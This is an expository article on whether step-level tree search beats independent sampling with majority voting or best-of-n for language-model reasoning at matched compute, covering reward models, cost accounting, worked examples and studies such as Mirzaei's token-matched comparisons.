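# Tree search versus simple sampling for language model reasoning at equal compute

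## Sampling whole answers and searching over steps

A language model can spend more computation on a problem than a single answer takes. One way is to write many complete answers independently and then pick one by some rule. Another is tree search, in which a program stops the model partway, scores its partial solutions, discards the weak ones and has the model continue only from the promising ones. It is called tree search because the partial solutions branch out from the problem like a tree. Both approaches use test-time compute, the computation a trained model uses while answering. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) classes both as external methods and separates them from internal ones, in which the model writes a longer chain of reasoning before it answers.

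Either approach may improve merely because it gets more compute. The useful comparison therefore gives both the same budget.

### How a model writes an answer

Language models generate text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. A decoding strategy picks one, the program appends it, and the cycle repeats, as Sharon describes in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026). Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which a setting called temperature sharpens or flattens. At temperatures near zero, sampling is almost greedy, while higher temperatures make improbable tokens more likely to be drawn.

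Two sampled answers differ because each token drawn affects every token after it. GSM8K is a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). In one of them, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the task is to find how many each person gets. One sample may begin with "4 × 2" and another with "4 × 12", and each then continues from its own first step.

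Writing out the working makes a model's answers much more accurate. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final number, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

### Three ways to count five answers

The generator is the model that writes solutions, and the evaluator is whatever scores them. Suppose the generator returns these five solutions to the cookie problem, and the evaluator gives each a score between 0 and 1. The correct answer is 6.

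| Sample | Working | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 12 = 48 cookies; 48 ÷ 16 = 3 | 3 | 0.58 |
| B | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96 cookies; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | 0.71 |
| C | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 80 cookies; 80 ÷ 16 = 5 | 5 | 0.83 |
| D | 12 × 4 = 48 cookies; 48 ÷ 16 = 3 | 3 | 0.55 |
| E | 4 × 2 = 8 cookies; 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.12 |

Majority voting returns the most frequent final answer, which is 3 here. Best-of-n returns the answer with the highest score, which is 5. Under coverage, a problem counts as solved if any sample is correct, so this one counts because B is correct.

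Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced majority voting, which they called self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The method discards the reasoning and returns the most common final answer among the samples. It needs no evaluator, but a program must be able to check whether two answers are equal, so it suits numbers and multiple choice better than essays. With 40 samples at a temperature of 0.7, it raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K. The method relies on right answers agreeing and wrong answers differing from one another. In the cookie example, two samples share a misreading and outvote B.

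The accuracy of best-of-n depends heavily on its evaluator. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 answers per problem and returned the one that a trained verifier ranked highest. When they varied the number of samples, accuracy rose up to 400 and then declined. They attributed the decline to the growing risk that the samples would include a wrong solution that the verifier ranked highest.

Coverage is a measurement, since nobody can compute it without the answer key. Programmers know it as pass@k. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, estimate it from *N* samples of which *c* are correct:

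pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *N*, so the formula gives the chance that *k* samples drawn at random from the *N* include at least one correct one. The reported figure is the average over all problems. For the cookie problem, with one correct sample in five, pass@1 is 0.2, pass@2 is 0.4 and pass@5 is 1.

Coverage can be far higher than the accuracy of the answers actually returned. Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the largest gain from any of their selection methods, which included majority voting and reward models, was from 40.50% to 41.41%. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) reports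 a smaller gap with eight samples per problem from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Coverage was 79.8%, against 72.7% for best-of-n and 71.4% for majority voting.

A method that chooses among a fixed set of samples cannot have higher accuracy than their coverage, the fraction of problems with at least one correct sample. Search can exceed the coverage of independent sampling because it changes which solutions the generator writes.

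### Searching over steps

A step is the unit at which a search may branch or prune, such as a line, a sentence or an equation. Step boundaries are a matter of convention. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their generator to end each step with a newline. Short steps let a search branch or prune more often but increase the number of branches and the compute required, as Wei, Zhang and colleagues note in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026).

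Every search over steps repeats some version of the same loop. The generator proposes several next steps for a partial solution, the evaluator scores them, the program keeps some and drops the rest, and the generator extends the ones that were kept. Dropping a partial solution permanently is called pruning. The loop ends when a solution passes a test for completeness or the budget runs out.

Beam search is the plainest form. It holds *b* partial solutions at a time, samples *K* continuations of each, scores all *b* × *K* candidates and keeps the best *b*. With the settings that Cinquin and colleagues used, *b* = 4 and *K* = 6, that means up to 24 candidates in every round. (An older procedure of the same name works on single tokens and ranks them by probability alone.)

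Now run one round on Beth's cookies with *b* = 2. The generator samples five first steps, which happen to match the openings of A to E. After the program merges duplicates, three remain, and the evaluator scores them:

- "4 × 2 = 8 dozen": 0.92
- "4 × 12 = 48 cookies": 0.40
- "4 × 2 = 8 cookies": 0.05

Beam search keeps the top two and drops "8 cookies", so the generator never writes the rest of sample E. The generator then extends the two that remain. From "8 dozen" it might propose "8 × 12 = 96" and "8 × 12 = 80", and the next round of scoring might catch the error in sample C, which best-of-n ranked first.

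Other searches differ mainly in what they extend next. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), which calls a step a thought, has the language model score partial solutions. Depending on the task, it extends either the best few at the current depth, as in beam search, or a single branch until it looks hopeless, then goes back to an earlier partial solution. Best-first search extends the highest-scoring unexpanded partial solution in the tree, at any depth. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) starts again from the root each time, follows branches that have scored well on average or that it has rarely visited, and expands the tree where it stops.

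Solution length seems to influence how systems search. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026, full version) surveys existing systems and finds that they tend to rank many alternatives side by side when solutions are short, as in the Game of 24, a puzzle of three arithmetic operations. On longer tasks such as crosswords, they tend to follow one path to its end before comparing it with others.

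### Where the scores come from

The easiest evaluator to set up is the generator itself, prompted to rate the partial solution. The rating may be a number from 0 to 10, or a word such as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" that the program converts to a number. This requires no additional training, but the model has to detect its own mistakes.

An outcome reward model (ORM) scores complete answers. Developers train it on finished solutions, each labeled right or wrong. These labels are easy to produce when a program can check the final answer, but a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning is also labeled right.

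A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. To train theirs, Lightman and colleagues had people label 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral. Their PRM estimates the probability that each step is correct, and they multiply these probabilities to score the whole solution, so steps at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 give 0.51. A PRM can be used without search, and Lightman and colleagues used theirs only for best-of-n. It solved 78.2% of their MATH test problems and beat both an outcome reward model and majority voting at every sample size.

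A value model estimates the value of a partial solution, which is the probability that the generator will reach a correct answer if it continues from there. To produce training labels, developers let the generator finish the same partial solution several times and check how many of the completions, or rollouts, are correct. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) uses eight rollouts per step.

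A step can be correct and still have low value. Suppose a solution has already gone wrong with "48 cookies" and continues "There are 16 people to share them". That line is true, so a PRM that scores it by itself should rate it highly. A value model should rate it low, because the solution is heading for the wrong answer, 3. Papers often blur correctness and value, partly because many PRMs learn from rollouts. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained their PRM this way and describe its outputs as value estimates.

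Finally, some tasks have exact checkers, which are programs that decide correctness with certainty. Lean, a system for formal proofs, accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones. Unit tests do a similar job for code, but a program can pass every test and still contain a bug. With an exact checker, a problem is solved whenever at least one sampled answer is correct, so coverage equals the share of problems solved. A checker that needs a finished answer gives little guidance to a search over steps, although a program can sometimes rule out a dead end early, such as a division by zero in the Game of 24.

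Evaluators have also come to use more compute. *ScalePRM* (2025) includes a PRM that generates a rationale before judging each step, so scoring also requires generating tokens.

### The case for search and the case against

Cobbe and colleagues observed in 2021 that solutions which veer off course quickly become unrecoverable, and this is the basic motive for search. They were describing GPT-3 models, but the argument is general. Best-of-n generates every solution to the end, even after an error has ruined it, whereas a search can stop at the first bad line. Search also reuses good beginnings. The model generated "8 dozen" separately for samples B and C, but a beam search would generate it once and try several continuations. Some systems, including ETS, a method listed in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), also let branches share the stored computation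 for a common opening.

In a toy example, a solution has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, and one wrong step ruins the answer. A single sample succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35%. Two complete samples, with a perfect choice between them, use twenty steps and succeed 58% of the time. Search can use the same twenty steps to sample two candidates for each step, with a perfect evaluator keeping a right one whenever there is one. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.99, and the whole solution with probability 0.99¹⁰, about 90%.

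The calculation so far assumes a perfect evaluator. If the evaluator instead chooses correctly only three times in four when exactly one of two candidates is right, each step succeeds with probability 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.75 = 0.945, and the search's overall success rate drops to 57%. Search still beats best-of-2, which drops to 46% with an equally accurate evaluator. But a fragment is usually harder to score than a finished answer. Cobbe and colleagues found that predicting correctness at every token was a harder and noisier task than judging the full solution. If the evaluator is right three times in four on finished answers but only three times in five on fragments, search falls to 43%, below best-of-2. The calculation also favors search by ignoring the compute used for scoring, since search needs ten rounds of scoring and best-of-2 needs one.

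The loss comes from pruning. Sharon points out that beam search cannot reconsider a partial solution once it has dropped it, even if it would have led to the answer. In the cookie problem, "8 dozen" is the only correct first step and also the only one that does not yet give a number of cookies, so an evaluator that rewards apparent progress could easily rank it last of the three. Both surviving branches would then start from a wrong count, and scoring their later steps accurately would not bring back the correct branch. Independent sampling avoids this risk because it completes sample B regardless of how its first line would score, so even a bad evaluator judges it as a complete answer.

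How much this matters in practice depends heavily on the scores. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) ran the same beam search on three models and changed only the evaluator. With a PRM, widening the beam from one partial solution to four raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. With scores based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds its own text, accuracy stayed flat for one model and fell by 3.9 and 5.4 points for the other two. Wide beams use more compute than narrow ones, though, so these figures do not show that independent samples would have done worse with the same compute.

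Studies disagree on whether searching over steps beats sampling whole answers. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives an advantage for beam search over best-of-n in a theoretical setting where token probabilities guide the pruning and a reward model scores only complete responses. Cinquin and colleagues tested real models on 23 sets of mathematics problems and found that search guided by a process reward model gave no significant gain over best-of-n and used more compute. Early pruning frees tokens for better attempts but also discards answers that plain sampling would have kept, and it is unclear which effect is larger at equal compute.

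## Equal budgets and fair baselines

Whether search beats sampling at equal compute depends partly on how compute is measured. Researchers count model calls, generated tokens, total tokens, money, arithmetic operations or waiting time, and two runs that are equal on one measure can differ tenfold on another. The result also depends on how strong the independent sampling baseline is, which varies with the number of answers sampled and the method for choosing one.

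### What counts as cost

The number of model calls is the easiest measure of compute to obtain, since a researcher can often work it out before running anything. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a rough proxy for compute and counts every sampled output as a separate call. A one-line output then counts the same as a whole solution, so the measure penalizes step-by-step search, which makes many short calls, and favors methods that make a few long ones. In multi-agent debate, copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own, so each round uses more tokens than the last, but every reply still counts as one call.

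*(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026), a paper on image generation, uses a finer version of this count. It counts each sampled token and each verifier call as one evaluation, though the two take different amounts of time. Its formula multiplies the verification term by 1 + *L* when a search runs each candidate *L* steps ahead before scoring it.

Counting generated tokens measures how much text the models write. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) gives every method 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 output tokens and stops a search once it has used them. Counting only output tokens favors search with a trained scorer, because a typical process reward model reads text and returns a number without writing anything. It could read every partial solution dozens of times without adding to the count.

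Total token counts include input as well as output, which makes a large difference for methods that check their work. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) compares a verifier with majority voting over samples from Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Per problem, the verifier generates 44,761 tokens and reads 71,628, while one sampled solution generates 5,284 and reads 795. The verifier therefore uses as many tokens as 8 samples if only output is counted, but as many as 19 if input is counted too. Counting input more than doubles the number of votes in the baseline because each sample reads only the question.

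Companies that sell access to models usually charge different rates for reading and writing. Wang and colleagues write the price of a run as

price = α₁ × input tokens + α₂ × output tokens

where the provider sets α₁ and α₂. If a user draws several outputs from one prompt, the input counts once, which favors sampling many answers to the same question. Price also reflects the size of the model, which token counts ignore. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the cheaper GPT-3.5 as the evaluator in a tree-of-thoughts search, the bill for 100 Game of 24 puzzles fell from $159.87 to $33.53. The disadvantage is that prices change, so a ranking by price can go out of date while the methods stay the same.

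Floating-point operations, or FLOPs, are the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. Wei and colleagues propose an estimate that does not depend on prices or hardware:

C ≈ 2 · P_policy · T_policy + 2 · P_eval · T_eval + C_verify

The first term is the generator's cost. P_policy is its number of parameters, and T_policy is the number of tokens it processes over the whole run. The factor of 2 accounts for the roughly one multiplication and one addition that each parameter takes part in per token. The second term is the same calculation for the evaluator. C_verify is the cost of any exact checking, such as running unit tests or a proof checker. The cost of majority voting includes only the first term.

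The estimate assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. For models that activate only some of their parameters at a time, only the active ones count. The estimate also omits the additional computation for attention, which relates each token to earlier ones and takes more computation as the text gets longer. Wei and colleagues offer the formula as a rough proxy, not as a model of real systems. Counting FLOPs favors methods with small evaluators and penalizes methods that make a large evaluator process the same text repeatedly.

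Waiting time depends on how much work can run at once. With enough hardware, all the samples in best-of-n can run in parallel. Beam search must wait for scores after every step, and Monte Carlo tree search in its plain form chooses each expansion using the results of the previous ones. Waiting time therefore usually favors sampling. Scoring takes up a smaller share of waiting time than of FLOPs, though, because a model can read a long text in parallel but must write one token after another. Waiting times are hard to compare between papers because, as Wei and colleagues point out, some groups use clusters of data-center chips and others use consumer graphics cards.

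### A worked example

In an illustrative example, a solution has ten steps of 50 tokens each, the generator and the scorer each have 7 billion parameters, and the scorer returns a number without generating text. Best-of-16 generates 16 complete solutions of 500 tokens each, or 8,000 tokens in total. A beam search with 16 candidates at every step also generates 8,000 tokens (10 × 16 × 50).

The two runs differ in how much the scorer reads. In best-of-16 it reads each finished solution once, for a total of 8,000 tokens. In the beam search it scores 16 candidates after every step. If it starts from the beginning each time, it reads 50 tokens per candidate in the first round, 100 in the second and 500 in the last, so the total is 16 × (50 + 100 + … + 500) = 44,000 tokens. The formula then gives:

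- Best-of-16: 2 × 7 × 10⁹ × (8,000 + 8,000) ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs
- Beam search: 2 × 7 × 10⁹ × (8,000 + 44,000) ≈ 7.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs

The search costs 3.25 times as much, although both runs generated the same number of tokens. Other measures give other ratios:

| Measure | Best-of-16 | Beam search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls, including scoring | 32 | 320 | 10 |
| Generated tokens | 8,000 | 8,000 | 1 |
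| Total tokens | 16,000 | 52,000 | 3.25 |
| Price | $0.72 | $1.80 | 2.5 |
| FLOPs | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 7.3 × 10¹⁴ | 3.25 |
| Pauses for scoring | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The price row uses OpenAI's GPT-4 rates from August 2023, which Wang and colleagues list as $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. The table leaves out the text of the question and assumes that the generator never has to process its earlier output again.

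Caching removes the gap in FLOPs. A language model computes intermediate results for every token it processes, and a server can store these and reuse them when the text grows. A scorer with such a cache processes only the 50 new tokens of each candidate, or 8,000 tokens over the whole search, so the search uses the same compute as best-of-16. Whether the scorer can reuse results this way depends on the software and on how much memory the server has for storing them. If neither the scorer nor the generator has a cache, the generator also reprocesses the earlier steps every time it writes a new one. This adds 36,000 tokens, and the search uses 5.5 times as much compute as best-of-16.

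Even when the server caches everything, the search generates many more tokens than best-of-16 if the evaluator writes out its reasoning before each score. At 50 tokens of reasoning per score, best-of-16 needs 800 extra tokens for its 16 scores, while the search needs 8,000 extra tokens for its 160 scores.

The scorer's share of compute also affects how many samples the baseline can draw at an equal budget. Majority voting has no scorer, so it can draw 32 samples with the compute used by best-of-16 and 104 with the compute used by the uncached search. Wei and colleagues report that using roughly 20–30% of inference compute for evaluation gave robust gains across the studies they surveyed. In this example, the scorer uses 50% of the compute in best-of-16 and 85% in the uncached search.

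Matching the methods on the number of finished answers would hide most of this work. If the beam search keeps four partial solutions per round, it ends with four finished ones and would be matched with best-of-4. Best-of-4 writes only 2,000 tokens, a quarter of what the search writes, and the uncached search uses 13 times as many FLOPs as best-of-4.

Real measurements show a similar gap. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), an audit of search methods for planning workflows, counts every token used to produce the candidates, including discarded text. With the model Qwen3.5-9B, the tree search MO-Tree made 33.6 calls per task, kept 7.3 candidates and used 285,000 tokens. Independent sampling made 34 calls, kept all 34 candidates and used 253,000 tokens. At that rate, 7.3 independent samples would have used about a fifth as many tokens as the search. Matching on calls came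 much closer to equalizing token use in this case, but the search still used 13% more.

These independent samples used the same prompt as CoT-tree, another tree method in the audit, so any gain CoT-tree has over them cannot be due to better prompt wording rather than search.

### How far sampling gets on its own

Independent sampling can be a strong baseline because even a generator that is usually wrong can produce a correct answer if it is sampled enough times. If it solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent samples is correct is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At *p* = 0.1, that chance is 81% with 16 samples.

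That formula holds for a single problem. Plugging in the average *p* for a whole benchmark overstates coverage. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the generator solves one 39% of the time and the other 1% of the time. The average is 20%, so the formula would predict 97% coverage with 16 samples. Actual coverage is almost 100% on the easy problem and 15% on the hard one, an average of 57%. Additional samples add little on the easy problem, which the generator has usually solved already, and raise coverage slowly on the hard one.

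*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found this pattern with Pythia models on 128 problems from MATH. The paper tracks the negative logarithm of the success rate, which reaches zero when success is certain. With more attempts, it shrank exponentially on each problem, but for the average over problems it shrank only as a power law, which is much slower. The difference comes from a long tail of problems that the models almost never solve. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same behavior for any distribution of difficulty that has a power-law shape near *p* = 0. Researchers therefore cannot compute a coverage baseline from single-sample accuracy and have to draw the samples.

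Search also has the most room to improve coverage on the hardest problems. If pruning and branching raised the chance that each finished solution to the hard problem is correct from 1% to 5%, 16 solutions would include a correct one 56% of the time instead of 15%. Even a perfect search could hardly improve coverage on the easy problem, because 16 samples almost always solve it.

### When votes converge on a wrong answer

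Coverage assumes that something can recognize the correct answer. Majority voting doesn't require this, but as the number of samples grows, it settles on the generator's most common answer. Wang and colleagues model the simplest case, in which each sample is right with probability *p* and the vote is correct if more than half of the samples are right. With more samples, the chance of a correct vote approaches 1 if *p* is above 0.5 and 0 if *p* is below 0.5, but slowly when *p* is near 0.5. When wrong answers differ from one another, the correct answer only needs to be more common than any single wrong answer.

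Suppose that on the problem about Beth's cookies, the generator answers 6 (correct) 30% of the time, 3 (wrong) 40% of the time, and various other numbers the rest of the time. A vote over many samples almost always returns 3, so its accuracy falls from 30% with one sample toward zero as the budget grows. Coverage, the chance that at least one sample is correct, is 99.7% with 16 samples.

Wang and colleagues tested this on questions whose correct answer was not the majority answer, and accuracy did fall as they drew more samples. Across their benchmarks, frequent answers were more likely to be right, which explains why voting helps on average.

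Voting can raise average accuracy even when it lowers accuracy on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test in graduate-level science. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained a great deal. Both models are small and did poorly on this test, and Llama started close to the 25% that guessing would give if each question had four options. The results are therefore weaker evidence about problems that the generator usually solves.

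Voting also helps little when independent attempts fail in the same way. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) tests DOLORES, a system that uses more tokens than its competitors because it spawns many reasoning threads. To match token use on each of four benchmarks, the paper ran the strongest competitor multiple times and took the majority answer. The number of runs was the ratio of DOLORES's token use to the competitor's, rounded up. Voting changed the competitor's score by between −0.019 and +0.024, and DOLORES scored higher on all four benchmarks. A more elaborate method can therefore beat voting at matched token use, in this case probably because repeated runs often stopped early or invented facts in similar ways.

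### What a perfect scorer would add

Best-of-n can find a correct answer that is rare, provided its scorer recognizes it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, work out how many samples this saves. They write *p(o)* for the probability that the model gives answer *o*, added up over all the reasoning that could lead to it. With *o\** as the correct answer, they define the gap

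Δ = p(o\*) − the largest p(o) among the wrong answers

and assume that Δ is positive, which means that the correct answer is the most likely one. Under that assumption, majority voting needs on the order of 1/Δ² samples to return it reliably, and best-of-n with a perfect scorer needs on the order of 1/Δ.

The correct answer has probability at least Δ, so the chance that it never appears in *n* samples is at most (1 − Δ)ⁿ, which is small once *n* is several times 1/Δ. Voting succeeds only if the correct answer gets more votes than its closest rival. Its expected lead grows in proportion to nΔ, while random variation in the vote grows as √n, so the lead exceeds the variation only when *n* is larger than about 1/Δ².

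The theorems also show that 2 log(1/δ)/Δ² samples are enough for voting to fail at most a fraction δ of the time, and 2 log(1/δ)/Δ are enough for best-of-n. For a 5% failure rate and a gap Δ of 0.1, that is about 600 samples for voting and 60 for best-of-n. For a gap of 0.02, it is about 15,000 for voting and 300 for best-of-n.

These are worst-case figures, and best-of-n often needs far fewer samples. If the right answer has probability 0.45 and the leading wrong answer 0.40, the gap Δ is 0.05 and the bound for best-of-n is 120 samples. But the chance that six samples all miss the right answer is 0.55⁶, or about 3%, so six are enough. With a perfect scorer, best-of-n still works when Δ is negative, while voting fails.

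The weak point is the scorer. Huang and colleagues say they can assume a reward that is highest only at the correct answer, since *p* is such a reward whenever Δ is positive. This is mathematically true, but nobody can read *p* directly from a model. Estimating it means sampling answers and counting them, which is majority voting. The advantage of best-of-n therefore has to come from a scorer that uses information the vote lacks, and that scorer takes additional compute.

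### Each method at its own cost

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tests these trade-offs directly. Many prompting methods have a model plan, criticize its own answer or choose among several attempts, and almost all of them make it write more. To separate the effect of prompting from that of the extra text, Mirzaei compared each method with majority voting at the number of generated tokens the method actually used.

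Earlier, Wang and colleagues gave every method the same limit of 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Voting usually matched or beat the more elaborate methods, but tree of thoughts with GPT-4 beat it on the Game of 24. Wang and colleagues tested 100 questions per dataset and reported no confidence intervals. Mirzaei estimates that samples of this size leave an uncertainty of roughly ±3 to ±8 points when comparing two methods, even if both answer the same questions.

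The new experiment used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, a subset of MATH. Mirzaei generated 16 independent solutions to every question, then drew groups of 1 to 16 solutions from this pool and took a vote within each group. This gave the accuracy and the average number of tokens used at each group size. A method justifies its budget only if its accuracy is above the resulting curve at the same number of tokens. Where a method's token use fell between two points on the curve, Mirzaei drew a straight line between them. The true curve lies above that line, so this slightly favors the method under test.

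Self-Refine, in which the model repeatedly criticizes and rewrites its answer, shows why the curve is needed. With the smallest model on GSM8K, it reached 72.0% accuracy, slightly above the 70.1% for a single sampled solution. But it used 1,784 tokens, and voting with that many tokens reached 78.3%.

Mirzaei measured uncertainty with a paired bootstrap, which draws 150 questions at random from the original 150, allowing repeats, and recomputes the difference between the two methods on those questions. The middle 95% of the differences from 10,000 such draws form the 95% confidence interval. A Holm correction then requires stronger evidence to account for the number of comparisons, since some will look significant by chance.

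No method significantly beat the voting curve in any of 36 comparisons. Methods did significantly worse in ten comparisons after correcting for multiple comparisons within each combination of model and benchmark, and in two after correcting across all 36. Every significant loss came from a method in which the model judged or rewrote its own output.

One of these methods was a form of best-of-n without a trained scorer. The model wrote eight solutions, then read all eight and picked one. The table compares its accuracy with voting at the same token cost and with a simple vote count over the very same eight solutions:

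| Model and benchmark | Model picks | Voting at equal cost | Difference in points (95% interval) | Vote over the same eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.1% | −7.7 (−13.3 to −2.2) | 79.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 54.8% | −8.1 (−14.2 to −2.1) | 58.0% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 88.9% | −4.9 (−9.9 to −0.2) | 89.3% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 66.1% | −14.1 (−20.0 to −8.4) | 69.3% |
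| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 93.2% | −2.6 (−5.8 to +0.4) | 92.7% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 73.7% | −2.4 (−6.2 to +1.2) | 72.7% |

The last column is the cleanest evidence because the solutions are identical and only the final choice differs. For models below 7 billion parameters, counting scored 5 to 17 points higher than judging. At 7 billion, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

The gap closed mainly because larger models agreed with the majority vote more often. On GSM8K, the model's pick differed from the majority answer on 30 questions at 1.5B, 17 at 3B and 8 at 7B. When the two differed and exactly one was right, the model was right only 12.5%, 21.4% and 20.0% of the time, respectively. The 1.5B model also chose the first solution on its list about three-quarters of the time.

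These figures count only generated tokens, which favors the self-judging method because it has to reread eight full solutions. When Mirzaei also counted input tokens, the deficit for the 3B model on MATH-500 grew from 14.1 to 16.8 points.

The 7B result on MATH-500 calls for particular caution. Mirzaei capped each reply at 1,024 tokens, which cut off some long solutions before they reached an answer. On the 109 questions where every method gave a readable answer, the model's pick scored 2.7 points above voting at equal compute, compared with 2.4 points below it on the full set. Those 109 questions are easier than the rest, so neither figure is conclusive. The intervals also exclude the variation from rerunning the random methods.

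Mirzaei tested ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, Plan-and-Solve, Self-Refine, two versions of Reflexion, self-judged best-of-n and multi-agent debate, but no tree search, and mentions tree of thoughts only as related work. The results are indirect evidence about search, because a small model that chooses poorly among its own finished solutions is unlikely to judge unfinished ones well. But search also changes which solutions the generator writes, which the experiment did not measure. It also did not test trained scorers, and Mirzaei cites earlier work in which a model trained to verify its answers beat majority voting at about 7 billion parameters.

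### What a sound comparison reports

A useful report gives an accuracy curve for each method over the range of budgets that matters, with the evaluator's compute included. A single budget is not enough because the more accurate method may change as the budget grows. Wei and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against total FLOPs, along with tokens per solved problem and a measure of how well the work runs in parallel. They explain that nobody can reconstruct such curves from past papers because many do not report how many tokens their reward models processed, and because the generators range from about 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. A baseline curve is easier to produce, since it needs only one pool of samples per benchmark.

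Sampling should get as much tuning as search. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes choosing the number of samples that gives the best expected result while keeping generation and evaluation together within the budget. That number may be well below the maximum the budget allows, because more samples can lower accuracy when the scorer is imperfect. Different rules for combining answers should also be tested. Wang and colleagues found that weighting each vote by the model's confidence in the answer beat plain voting on GSM8K and MATH but did worse on three other datasets. For both methods, tuning should use problems separate from those in the final comparison.

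Choosing the number of samples separately for each question could make the baseline stronger, but this has proved difficult. In the GPQA experiment, Bahuguna calculated that choosing the best number of votes for each question would put accuracy 14 to 17 points above a single sample. That calculation uses the answer key and somewhat overstates the gain. Two simple rules, one based on agreement among the first few samples and the other on the model's uncertainty about its tokens, did essentially no better than always taking 64 votes.

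Both methods should use the same evaluator. If beam search uses a trained process reward model and the baseline is plain majority voting, any advantage for beam search may come entirely from the reward model. A best-of-n baseline with the same reward model separates the effect of search from the effect of the reward model. Majority voting should still be included to test whether the evaluator is worth the compute it uses.

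A report should separate final accuracy from coverage because they measure different things. Hariri and colleagues distinguish the performance of the whole system from the quality of its pool of candidates. A search might produce a correct solution more often than sampling does but still return a wrong one because the final selection is poor. Or it might return more correct answers despite lower coverage, because pruning removed wrong solutions that would have scored highly. Readers need both numbers to tell these cases apart.

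Differences of a few points need a significance test that compares the methods on the same questions, with a correction when there are many comparisons. With 150 questions, Mirzaei could typically detect differences of about five or six points. Detecting a smaller advantage for search would require a larger test set, and repeated runs would show how much of the advantage depends on chance.

Missing runs can also bias a comparison. In an early version of Mirzaei's experiment, 151 requests failed because the prompt containing all eight solutions was too long for the server. Most of the failures were on hard questions, which have long solutions. For the smallest model on MATH-500, ordinary chain-of-thought prompting scored 67.9% on the remaining questions and 47.3% on the full set.

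Researchers should also check that the method under test ran. Reflexion prompts the model to label its answer correct or incorrect and retries only if the label is "incorrect". The 1.5B model labeled its first answer correct on every question, so the test of reflection measured a single attempt. A search can similarly fail to select among candidates if those at each step are nearly identical or its evaluator gives them all the same score. Counting how often pruning separated different candidates would reveal this.

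## Tree of thoughts with a prompted evaluator

In tree of thoughts, a single language model proposes the steps and, with a different prompt, rates the partial solutions. Yao, Yu and colleagues introduced the method in *Tree of Thoughts* and tested it mainly on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to make 24, using each number exactly once. They used 100 puzzles, ranked 901 to 1,000 in a list of 1,362 sorted from easy to hard by how long people take to solve them. Several later papers reuse the same 100, so the evidence about the method depends heavily on one small set.

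### One puzzle through the tree

A step is one equation. Each equation replaces two numbers with one, so three of them finish the puzzle.

The propose prompt shows the model the numbers that remain and asks for possible next steps. The model lists several in one reply, which helps it avoid the repetition common in independent samples of such short text. But Sharon warns in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* that models asked for a list tend to fall back on a few high-probability ideas, so the list may be less varied than independent samples.

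The program then uses the value prompt to have the model judge whether the leftover numbers can still make 24. The model may try a few combinations before it answers "sure", "likely" or "impossible". The program collects three such judgments for every candidate, converts them to a score and keeps the five highest-scoring candidates.

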